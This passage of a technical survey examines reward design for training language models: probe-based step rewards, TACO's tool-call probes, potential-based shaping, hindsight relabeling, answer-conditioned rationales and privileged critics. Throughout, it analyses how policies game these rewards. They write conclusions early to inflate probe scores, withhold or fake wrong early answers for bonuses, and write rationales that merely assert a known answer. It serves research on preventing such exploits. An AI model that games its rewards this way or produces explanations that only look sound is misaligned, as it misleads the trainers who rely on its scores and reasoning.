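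where q is the question, pᵢ is the attempt up to step i, p_masked is the same text masked out, and sₜ is the part of the model solution from step t onward. The last such part may be little more than the answer itself, so a step that just states the answer could score well. But Zhong and colleagues use these scores only when every attempt in the group has failed, and an attempt that states the right answer early will usually end with it too.

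### Writing the conclusion early

A probe's forced answer depends on what the policy has written so far. If the policy has already written "so the answer is 15", the forced answer will almost certainly be 15, and it will stay 15 at every later probe. A trainer who rewards the scores themselves then rewards all the later steps, even if they contributed nothing.

Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.10 before the policy begins, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90 after its three steps. If each step's score is the probability after it, the total is 1.70. A policy that writes the same conclusion in its first step scores 0.90 three times, for a total of 2.70, though its answer is no better. If each step's score is instead the change in probability, the total is 0.80 in both cases. Feng, Wu and colleagues, whose method the next part describes, call the exploit of writing the conclusion early "answer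 leakage", although the text that leaks into the probe is the policy's own conclusion and the trainer uses the reference only to score it.

A policy often commits to an answer early when it has a shortcut to it. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose index number was the answer. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if its answer was right with this hint and wrong without it. The probability of the reference answer rose much earlier in shortcut attempts than in honest ones, and the area under this probability curve separated the two with an AUC of 0.947.

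The same readout failed in another experiment, where the checker also accepted any number divisible by 5. The AUC fell to 0.100, far worse than guessing, because the policy settled early on a wrong number and the probability of the reference answer stayed low. Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.904 by instead measuring how concentrated the policy's probabilities were on a few answers, right or wrong. A low early score against the reference therefore doesn't show that a policy is still working on the problem.

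### Probes before and after a tool call

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this exploit by rewarding a difference between two probes. The method, Tool-Augmented Credit Optimization, trains models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or rotate them. A crop may reveal a detail that was too small to read, change nothing, or turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the final mark doesn't distinguish these cases.

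The first probe comes after the policy's initial reasoning and before its code runs. The second comes after the tool has returned an image and the policy has reasoned about it. Each probe inserts the marker that opens an answer and lets the model complete it. A rule-based checker then gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for one it cannot read. If a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, the value of the call is

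$$\Delta=r_{\text{out}}(a_2)-r_{\text{out}}(a_1)$$

Feng and colleagues compare this with a version that rewards the sum of the two scores.

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −2 | 0 |
| Unreadable | Right | 1 | 1 |

A correct answer written before the call earns 2 under the sum, even if the call was pointless, and nothing under the difference. Feng and colleagues prove a general form of this. If some change to the early reasoning adds the same amount δ to both scores, then

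$$(r_{\text{out}}(a_2)+\delta)-(r_{\text{out}}(a_1)+\delta)=\Delta$$

so the difference stays the same while the sum grows by 2δ. In particular, if both probes copy one answer that the policy has already written, the difference is zero.

The proof is correct, but writing the answer early doesn't always shift both scores equally. Take an attempt that would have been wrong before the call and right after it. If the policy writes the right answer early, the first score rises from −1 to +1, while the second stays at +1. The difference drops from 2 to 0, so the policy loses reward by answering early rather than just getting no bonus for it.

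In training, the reward for the final answer rose fastest at first in the version with the sum, then levelled off and ended below that of ordinary GRPO, while TACO's ended highest. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged 60.4% before training, 67.5% after training with the sum and 72.0% with the difference. With the sum, the policy also gave the longest responses and its outputs lost variety fastest. TACO's responses shortened from about 720 to 640 tokens.

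Feng and colleagues conclude that the policy trained on the sum was writing its answers early to inflate the probe score. This is plausible, since a policy that commits to an answer before looking closely will often be wrong. But the curve shows the reward for the final answer, which early writing doesn't inflate. A count of early answers would be more direct evidence. It is also unclear how much the difference itself helps. When Feng and colleagues varied its weight from 0.05 to 0.50, the average over twelve benchmarks stayed between 67.7% and 68.1%, and they didn't try a weight of zero. The 4.5-point gap may mostly reflect harm from the sum.

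### Holding the answer back

The second row of the table suggests an exploit in the opposite direction. A policy that answers wrongly first and rightly afterwards gets a difference of 2, while one that was right all along gets 0. A policy could therefore gain by keeping its answer out of the early reasoning, or by writing a wrong guess there. It could also call the tool first and think about the question afterwards. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the difference includes the effects of both the new image and the reasoning after the call, so the tool would get credit for work the policy could have done without it. An unreadable first answer also helps the policy, with a difference of 1, although Feng and colleagues say that a score of 0 neither rewards nor penalises the call.

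TACO's other reward terms don't prevent this. The main one, A₁, is the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer, plus a small reward for following the output format. The second, A₂, is the difference after GRPO has normalised it within the group, with a weight of 0.15. Suppose all eight attempts at a question end with the right answer in the right format, and two of them were wrong before the tool call. Every A₁ is then zero, so the only remaining signal is A₂, which favours the two attempts that started with a wrong answer. The difference is 2 for those two and 0 for the other six, which makes A₂ +1.73 and −0.58, or +0.26 and −0.09 after weighting.

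Feng and colleagues use a rule called *outcome-gated advantage routing* to decide which parts of an attempt receive A₁. If the call turned a wrong answer into a right one, the whole attempt receives it. If the answer was already right, only the reasoning before the call receives it, which discourages needless calls. If the call made a right answer wrong, the rule penalizes the code and the later reasoning and switches off A₂.

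This rule slightly increases the incentive to hold back. Suppose four of the eight attempts are now wrong throughout, two are right throughout, and two go from wrong to right. A₁ is +1 for right final answers and −1 for wrong ones. With the weighted A₂ added, the early reasoning receives +0.91 in the attempts that were right throughout and +1.26 in those that went from wrong to right. The code receives −0.09 and +1.26, respectively. No term penalises a wrong early answer if the final one is right.

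Several things limit the incentive to hold back a right answer. A policy that does so risks ending with a wrong one if the tool's output misleads it, and the final answer has far more weight than the difference. An attempt that answers directly without the tool has no difference to score, so it keeps its full reward for being right. Feng and colleagues also removed questions that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, so groups with only right answers become common only as the policy improves. The trained model was faster than its rivals, which Feng and colleagues attribute to fewer tool calls, and this is some evidence against widespread needless calling. But a policy can hold back an answer and still make only one call. The first probe's scores throughout training would show whether this happened, but Feng and colleagues published curves only for the final-answer reward, response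 length and variety.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Rewarding differences is an old idea in reinforcement learning. *Reward shaping* means adding rewards along the way to speed up learning, and it can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides, recalls a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles to collect the reward for moving toward its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The trainer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds for each move from s to s′ the reward

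$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the factor by which the trainer discounts later rewards. The bicycle then loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over N steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

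This is why the gains in the earlier example totaled 0.80 whether the policy wrote its conclusion in the first step or the third. Padding can't increase the total, though individual steps can still earn positive rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

The best policy stays the same only if the policy can't influence the first and last terms that remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the first term is harmless because the starting state doesn't depend on the policy. The last term is a problem in tasks that end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this with an agent that can finish in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent gets 1,000 for the first and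 110 for the second, so it learns to prefer the worse one. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends fixes this.

Information-gain rewards usually don't set the last potential to zero. They add up to the final probability of the reference answer minus a constant, so they act as an extra reward for that probability. This extra reward mostly agrees with the mark for the final answer, but wrong attempts can earn it too. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also keeps the last potential, in a different setting. It claims that its shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but its shaping terms add up to a bonus for the finished response, which Grześ would set to zero.

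TACO departs from the theorem at both the first and last potentials. Feng and colleagues use the probe score as the potential and cite Ng and colleagues' result, but they call this a soundness argument, not a full guarantee, partly because GRPO normalises the difference within each group. A more basic problem is that the first probe comes after the policy has written its early reasoning, so the subtracted score depends on what the policy wrote, and the policy can raise its reward by lowering that score. Setting only the last potential to zero would make this worse, because the total would be −r_out(a₁), which gives a reward of 1 for a wrong early answer and −1 for a right one.

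A third probe, before any reasoning, would remove the incentive to withhold a correct answer until after the tool call. Suppose the answer at this probe is wrong and scores −1. A policy that is right both before and after the call gains 2 from its early reasoning and 0 from the tool. A policy that is wrong before the call and right after it gains 0 from its early reasoning and 2 from the tool. Both policies gain 2 in total, and the separate gains still show where the answer changed. Setting the last potential to zero as well would meet the theorem's conditions, at least before GRPO's normalisation.

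Even then, the theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy or that the original reward is sound. If a cue in the prompt reveals the answer, the policy with the highest reward for its final answers may already use the cue, and shaping won't change that.

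## Goals and explanations rewritten after the outcome is known

*Hindsight relabeling* changes the goal, label or explanation attached to an attempt after the trainer knows the outcome, whereas reward shaping leaves the goal unchanged. A failure at one task can then become a successful example of another. The risk is that the new label depends on events the policy could not have foreseen when it acted.

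### Storing a failure as a success

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary algorithm learns only that the shot failed, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

In Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), the policy receives a goal and its current state, then attempts the goal. The trainer stores every step with the original goal and the reward it earned. It then picks a goal that the attempt did achieve and stores every step again with the new goal and recalculated rewards. In the simplest version, the new goal is the attempt's final state. HER requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. One such algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action leads to.

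Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts by acting at random will almost never succeed. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task for up to 13 bits, and the same agent with HER solved it for up to 50.

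The argument for HER is that the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that HER's updates are correct on average if each action always leads from a given state to the same next state and the agent can reach every goal. A record of what an action did in a state then holds whenever the agent takes that action there again, whatever its goal. The proof covers updates that look one step ahead. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found a separate bias in updates that span several steps, which arises because the stored steps include actions the current policy would not take.

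### When chance affects the outcome

Suppose an agent must reach a goal, g, in a single move. It has tried action G 100 times while aiming at another goal, h, and reached g 10 times. It has tried action S 100 times while aiming at g and reached it 80 times. HER stores each attempt twice, once under its original goal and once under the place it reached.

| Action | Original records for g | Relabeled records for g | Estimated success | True success |
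|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | None | 10 successes out of 10 | 100% | 10% |
| S | 80 successes out of 100 | 80 successes out of 80 | 160 out of 180, or 89% | 80% |

The learner prefers G, which reaches g one time in ten. Each record of G that was relabeled with g is accurate, because the move did end on g. But HER stored the other 90 moves under h and under the places they reached, so none of them counts against G as a way to reach g.

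Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias and derive its size. In simplified form, with s for the state, a for the action, s′ for the next state and g for the relabeled goal,

$$P(s'\mid s,a,g)=\frac{P(g\mid s')}{P(g\mid s,a)}\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The left side is how often s′ follows the action among records labeled g, and P(s′ | s, a) is how often it really does. When G lands on g, the fraction is 1/0.1, so this landing appears ten times as often in the relabeled records as it really happens. If s and a fully determine s′, the fraction is 1 and the bias disappears. When chance affects the outcome, the relabeled goal is a form of leakage because it reveals how a random event turned out.

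New experience can correct the mistake in this example. If the agent then tries G 100 times while aiming at g, its failures enter the records for g, and the estimate falls to 30 out of 120, or 25%. The mistake can persist when the number of possible goals is very large. Schramm and colleagues note that HER usually trains on four or eight relabeled goals for each original one. If an action sends the agent to a random place and keeps it there, nearly all its original records are failures and all its relabeled ones are successes. With four relabeled goals for each original, the estimated success rate is about 80%, even if the true rate is close to zero.

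Blier and Ollivier proved that HER overestimates the value of such an action for every goal, and in their experiments HER learned to choose that action every time. They compare this to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff described in 1975, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was.

### Corrections to the rewards and the weights

In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) explained HER's bias differently. They argued that relabeling overstates an action's probability because it assumes that the policy would have chosen the same action if it had been aiming at the new goal. Their method multiplies original and relabeled rewards by different constants, so that the relabeled rewards are higher. It learned faster than HER on two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching for a target and flicking a spinner, though HER eventually caught up in some experiments. Constants that favoured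 the original rewards slowed learning.

In these simulations, chance presumably affects little beyond the starting positions and targets, so the results don't show that ARCHER corrects for luck. In the example above, ARCHER would make the error worse. If a success earns 0.5 in an original record and 2 in a relabeled one, constants that Lanka and Wu tried, G averages 2.00 and S averages 1.11, compared with 1.00 and 0.89 under HER.

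USHER, short for Unbiased Sampling for Hindsight Experience Replay, reduces the weight of lucky successes. Dividing by the fraction in the formula above would cancel the bias, but the relabeled records contain no failures to which a trainer could give more weight. USHER therefore also scores attempts against goals drawn at random, without regard to the outcome. If α is the share of goals drawn this way, the weight of each record is

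$$W=\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{\alpha P(g\mid s,a)+(1-\alpha)P(g\mid s')}$$

With α at one half, half of G's records for g have a 10% success rate and the other half a 100% rate, for an average of 55%. The formula gives each success a weight of 0.18 and each failure a weight of 2, which brings the weighted success rate to 10%, the correct value. But the weights depend on P(g | s, a), which in this one-step example is the same success rate that the learner has to estimate. USHER has to learn such probabilities with a neural network, and Schramm and colleagues estimate that it needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as HER in total.

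In a simulation with a traffic light, an agent trained with HER learned to run the red light, while one trained with USHER learned to wait. A simulated robot that threw a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On robot-arm tasks with no randomness, the two methods did about equally well. A physical robot had to get past an obstacle that sometimes blocked the shorter path. When the path was blocked, the robot reached 6 of 10 goals with USHER and 4 of 10 with HER, too few trials to show much. The proof that USHER is unbiased also assumes that the state contains everything relevant. The ball-throwing task broke this assumption because the wind stayed the same throughout an attempt and the robot couldn't observe it. USHER underestimated its reward on that task.

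### Policies that ask for a high score

A policy can learn to imitate lucky actions as if they were skilled, even if nobody relabels its goals. Some methods, such as Decision Transformer, train a policy to predict a past agent's action from the state and the total reward, or *return*, that the agent went on to earn. At deployment, the user asks for a high return and the policy does what high-scoring agents did.

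Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among past attempts that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble and won. A policy that copies these attempts gambles a third of the time and earns an average of

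$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5)=-0.17$$

More data wouldn't help, because the attempts that gambled and lost have a different return, so they never appear among the examples for a return of 1.

Paster and colleagues also proved when such a policy can be relied on. A policy that reproduces its data perfectly achieves a target z every time if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},z)$$

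Given the past states and actions, the target must add no information about what the environment will do next. A return of 1 fails this condition because it shows that any gamble the agent took succeeded. HER's relabeled goals fail it for the same reason.

ESPER sorts attempts into groups whose labels don't help a second network predict the environment's next state, then replaces each attempt's return with its group's average. In the gambling example, attempts that took the same action can form a group, so a lucky win's return changes from 1 to −2.5. On scales where the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.00 on the gambling task, 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. A policy conditioned on plain returns scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

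### Explanations written toward a known answer

Trainers of language models who use hindsight often keep the question and answer and create a new explanation to connect them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this part of a training loop. The model writes an explanation and an answer for each question, and the trainer keeps the explanations that end in the right answer. The trainer then fine-tunes the original model on them and repeats the process with the improved model. The loop stalls when the model can't solve any more questions, because failed attempts add no training data.

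To get past this point, STaR adds a step called *rationalization*. For each failed question, the prompt marks the correct answer and the model writes an explanation that leads to it. The trainer removes the hint before training, so the example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided. After this training, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached 72.5% on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, and rationalization made early progress especially fast.

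An example from STaR's prompts shows how an explanation can assume what it should derive. The question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The sample explanation, adapted from earlier work, is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. It gives no reason to reject "fruit basket", another option. The explanation seems adequate to someone who already knows the answer, but it wouldn't help anyone else choose between the two.

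Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RAVR*, argue that seeing the answer should improve a model's reasoning. Let x be the question, y\* the reference answer and z a piece of reasoning. Let s(z) be the probability that the model gives y\* after writing z, and μ the average of s(z) over the reasoning it would normally write. Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(z\mid x,y^{\star})=\frac{s(z)}{\mu}\,\pi(z\mid x)$$

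Once the model knows the answer, any reasoning that makes that answer more likely than average becomes more common, whether or not it is sound. Suppose a model writes a sound derivation 2% of the time and reaches the right answer in 90% of those cases. Another 4% of the time it simply asserts the right answer, and the rest of its reasoning always fails. Conditioning on the right answer raises the share of sound derivations from 2% to 31% and the share of bare assertions from 4% to 69%.

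The same formula describes the solutions a trainer gets by letting the model answer without help and keeping the correct attempts. If a model used the answer exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, showing it the answer would save time without changing the training data. Lee and colleagues applied the same filter to both sets of solutions and still measured a 16.2-point loss on MATH-500, which is evidence that real models don't use the answer this way.

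### What a correct final answer fails to catch

A right answer is evidence of sound reasoning only if unsound reasoning would probably have produced a different answer. A model that can see the answer can end with it regardless of the reasoning it wrote before, so a filter on the final answer tests very little of that reasoning.

The damage in Lee and colleagues' experiment grew with the amount of derivation a problem needed. The loss was zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 20.1 points on the two hardest levels. On problems from the AIME, a harder competition, accuracy was 44.4% after training on answer-shown solutions and 71.7% after training on blind ones. The model trained on answer-shown solutions also failed to finish more often, giving no readable answer to 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the model trained on blind solutions. It wrote longer solutions on the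 test than the other model, although the solutions it was trained on were shorter.

Lee and colleagues traced much of this to a small part of the text. They divided the answer-shown solutions by whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning and trained a model on each group. The model trained on solutions that stated the answer early scored 64.2%, and the other scored 86.2%. Models trained on blind solutions to the same two sets of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%. They then deleted only the line that first stated the answer from each early solution, typically about 1.4% of the text, and the score rose to 88.8%. Removing early statements therefore helps, but the score remains about 5 points below that of the model trained on blind solutions to the same problems.

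STaR shows the model the answer only for questions it has failed, and a version of this method scored 4.0 points lower than blind generation. This is compatible with the gains Zelikman and colleagues reported, for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests, where a model can select an option without deriving it, and CommonsenseQA is multiple-choice. Second, a weak model can improve with flawed explanations, but less than it would with blind ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, started at 79.6% on MATH-500 and reached 82.4% with solutions written with the answer shown and 89.7% with blind ones.

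Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that an obvious remedy, telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, made its explanation depend more on the answer. They measured this dependence by how much more certain the model was of each next word when it could see the answer. On their scale, it rose from 47.5 to 52.5, while the overlap in wording between explanation and answer fell only from 41.9 to 40.2. They suggest that the model must keep track of the answer to avoid stating it, like a person trying not to think of a white bear. The measurements fit this suggestion but don't test it directly.

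Dependence fell to 33.3 when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then filled it in. Peng and colleagues also trained models on the resulting explanations. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-shown explanations and 44.2% with the best version of the outline method. Part of the fall probably comes from the training questions, which were general chatbot requests with little competition mathematics. This comparison also had no model trained on blind explanations. A smaller experiment with open-ended requests included such a model, which scored 45.2 on the ArenaHard benchmark, against 44.0 for ordinary answer-shown explanations and 55.1 for the best outline method, so showing the answer did little harm there and could even help.

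### Penalizing the distance from blind reasoning

Lin and colleagues' method, RAVR, tries to use the answer without teaching the model to depend on it. They began with 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts. When they supplied the answer, the model wrote reasoning for 28 of them that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of signs that the writer had seen the answer. RAVR trains the model on such reasoning while keeping it close to what the model would write from the question alone. Its objective starts from

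$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(z\mid x,y^{\star})}\big[\log\pi(y^{\star}\mid x,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(z\mid x,y^{\star})\,\|\,\pi(z\mid x)\big]$$

The first term rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes answer-conditioned reasoning that contains text the model would be unlikely to write from the question alone. In practice, the reward counts only improvement over the average of question-only reasoning, and the penalty has more weight when that improvement is larger. The model also keeps training on questions without answers.

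The penalty discourages stating the answer suddenly when the question-only model would rarely do so. But training can reduce the divergence either by making the answer-conditioned reasoning more like an honest search or by giving the question-only reasoning the habits of a model that has already seen the answer. The divergence fell over training, which is compatible with either explanation. RAVR also prompts the model to hide its access to the answer, and this kind of instruction increased dependence in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

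Tests in which the model doesn't see the answer are better evidence. After training on general questions, the RAVR model scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, compared with 35.0% for GRPO. Their averages over six benchmarks were 44.8% and 43.5%. After training on mathematics, the averages were 45.0% and 43.3%, and RAVR scored higher on all four mathematics tests. These gains make it unlikely that the model learned only to rationalize, though the experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Without the reward for answer-conditioned reasoning, RAVR did worse than GRPO, so the divergence penalty doesn't produce the gains by itself.

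### Relabeled runs of language agents

Trainers can also rewrite the goals of agents that follow written instructions, by having a language model describe what a failed run achieved. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to robot policies that take camera images and instructions as input. When a policy can't yet solve a task, the method trains it on the tasks its failed attempts did accomplish, so that progress carries over to the original task.

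*AgentHER* (2026) sets two conditions for relabeling a failed run. The agent's observations must support every factual claim in the new goal, and two language-model judges must each be confident that the run achieves it. These conditions guard against false successes, but a run that found a document by a wild guess can still satisfy both. The wording of a new goal can also give away the result. Suppose an agent searching for a hotel under $100 finds only the Station Hotel at $120. "Find a hotel under $125" would be a fair new goal. "Book the Station Hotel" would reveal what the policy was supposed to discover by searching, even though the observations support that wording too.

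*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reports that relabeling raised success rates on every benchmark tested. Its agents collect written advice from past runs, and relabeling raised the share of successful runs behind that advice from half to about 66%. The agent also carries out the relabeled task again. If the system records the new result, a task that succeeded by luck the first time can be recorded as a failure. In the earlier example, rerunning G's ten lucky attempts with g as the goal would produce about one success.

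## Critics that see the reference answer

Unlike hindsight relabeling, a *critic* changes only how strongly training reinforces each token, not the attempt's goal. It is a second network, often a copy of the policy that outputs a single number, and it predicts the reward an unfinished attempt will earn. The trainer updates the policy using the advantage, which is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the critic predicts 0.3 just before some token, that token's advantage is +0.7 if the attempt earns 1 and −0.3 if it earns 0.

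GRPO has no critic and uses the group's average reward as the prediction for every token. A critic can revise its prediction as the attempt proceeds, so a token written when success is already nearly certain gets almost no credit. But judging a half-finished solution may require solving the problem. Trainers can make this easier by showing the critic the reference answer. This is one way an answer can leak, because the policy never reads the answer but still learns from the critic's predictions, which depend on it.

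### Why the prediction cancels out

Write h for the history, meaning the prompt and everything written so far, y for the next token, R for the final reward, and z for whatever extra information the critic has. If b(h, z) is the critic's prediction, the update for one token is

$$\big(R-b(h,z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)$$

The second factor is the direction in which the policy's parameters θ must move to make y more likely. The critic biases training only if the part of the update that contains b has an average other than zero. For a given h and z, that average is

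$$b(h,z)\sum_y P(y\mid h,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)$$

Now suppose that z is independent of y given h, so that knowing z doesn't help anyone predict the next token. Then P(y | h, z) is just the policy's own probability π(y | h). A probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability itself, so the expression becomes

$$b(h,z)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid h)=b(h,z)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

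because the probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1. The result holds for any b, so even a bad critic only adds noise.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) applies this condition to language models. A fixed reference answer meets the condition because it existed before the attempt began and the policy chose its token, y, without seeing it. Other attempts at the same problem and their rewards also meet it, because the policy samples them separately. Later tokens of the same attempt, its realized reward and any feedback on it do not meet it, because they can depend on y.

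### An example with two actions

Suppose a policy chooses between action A, which earns a reward of 1, and action B, which earns 0. The logit θ sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e^−θ), so at θ = 0 each action has probability 0.5. The expected reward equals the probability of A, so the true gradient at θ = 0 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which gives the following updates.

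| Critic's prediction | Update after A | Update after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The realized reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predicting 0.5 leaves the average gradient unchanged and removes all of its variance. A critic that sees the realized reward predicts it perfectly, so the policy learns nothing. A critic that sees the right answer, A, still has to predict 0.5, because the answer doesn't determine which action the policy will choose.

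If the critic has only partial information about the action, the average update shrinks but doesn't vanish. If a later clue identifies the action correctly 80% of the time, the critic predicts 0.8 when the clue points to A and 0.2 when it points to B, and the average update falls to 0.16. Shrinking every update equally would only slow training, but real feedback seldom affects all updates equally. For example, if the critic reads a report that the policy's program crashed, it predicts a reward of 0. The actual reward is also 0, so the update doesn't discourage the line that caused the crash. Mistakes that produce no such report are still penalized in full.

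The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In GRPO, the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. That average includes the attempt's own reward, so it isn't independent of the attempt. But Venkatraman and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this only multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K for a group of K attempts. With eight attempts, the updates keep their direction and shrink to seven-eighths of their size.

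Rewards also leak into a critic's predictions if the trainer fits the critic to a batch of attempts and then uses it to score the same batch. Venkatraman and colleagues' system therefore scores each attempt before adding it to the critic's training data.

### Later events that reveal only luck

Some events that follow an action don't depend on it. Suppose a coin toss after the choice between A and B raises or lowers the reward by 10. With a prediction of 0.5, the updates are now 5.25 or −4.75. They still average 0.25, but it would take many attempts for the coin's effect to average out. A critic that sees the coin can predict 10.5 or −9.5, which makes every update 0.25 again. The toss meets the condition because it carries no information about the action, even though it comes later.

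*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) builds critics on this principle. One network summarizes the later part of an attempt for the critic. Another tries to predict the agent's action from the summary, and training penalizes the summary to the extent that it helps this prediction. The summary should then describe luck but not the agent's choice. The critic uses it to subtract the effect of luck, which Hindsight Experience Replay counts as skill. This safeguard depends on the second network, because the summary can still contain traces of the action that the network fails to detect.

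The method helps less when a model solves a mathematics problem alone, because a token may have influenced nearly all the text after it. It helps more when an agent uses outside tools, because the result depends more on chance events that the method can subtract, such as a website being down for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions.

### Critics for robots

Robotics researchers used privileged critics before language-model trainers did. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy in simulation to act on camera images, while its critic received the simulator's exact state, such as the positions of objects. The critic could then learn values without learning to interpret images. The design is called *asymmetric* because the policy (the actor) and the critic have different inputs.

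Baisero and Amato (2022) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that those images showed almost the whole workspace, so the policy could see nearly everything available to the critic. They prove that a critic that sees only the state can give incorrect value estimates when the policy has a limited view. One of their test tasks has a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and the agent can first visit a priest to learn which side is which. The state contains the agent's position and the location of heaven, but not whether the agent has visited the priest.

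Suppose agents that visited the priest always choose correctly, the others choose correctly half the time, and both kinds reach the fork equally often. The right prediction at the fork is 1 for agents that visited the priest and 0.5 for the others. A critic that sees only the state must predict 0.75 for both, so its prediction gives the visit no credit. Baisero and Amato also prove that the value of a state is generally not well defined, because it depends on which histories led there, and the mix of histories changes over time.

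This seems to contradict the derivation above, which allows any b(h, z) and therefore also a prediction from the state alone. The difference lies in how the trainer uses the prediction. Many trainers *bootstrap*, which means that they replace some of the actual reward with the critic's next prediction. If a token earns no immediate reward, and V is the critic's prediction, the fully bootstrapped advantage is

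$$\delta_t=V(h_{t+1},z)-V(h_t,z)$$

The critic's prediction before a token cancels out on average. Its prediction after the token depends on that token, so an error there changes what the policy learns. A setting called λ controls how much the trainer relies on the real reward rather than the critic's predictions. At λ = 1 the trainer uses only the real reward, so the critic can't bias the update. At lower values, the update is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the critic is accurate.

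Baisero and Amato's remedy is to give the critic both the history and the state. They proved that this critic's true values are correct on average for any history and tested it on eight navigation tasks with 20 runs each. The critic with only the state was competitive on one task and failed, learned slowly or became unstable on the others. Only the critic with both inputs led to a solution on the two versions of the heaven-and-hell task.

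The critic doesn't need the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that a critic that has the history can also be given any signal that depends on the current state, even an expert's recommended action, without changing the average gradient. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full state.

In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that the basic asymmetric method, though unbiased, can need a number of samples that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. They also designed a variant that weights the critic's values by estimates of the hidden state and needs only polynomially many samples when observations are informative enough.

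### Where a critic's mistakes can still reach the policy

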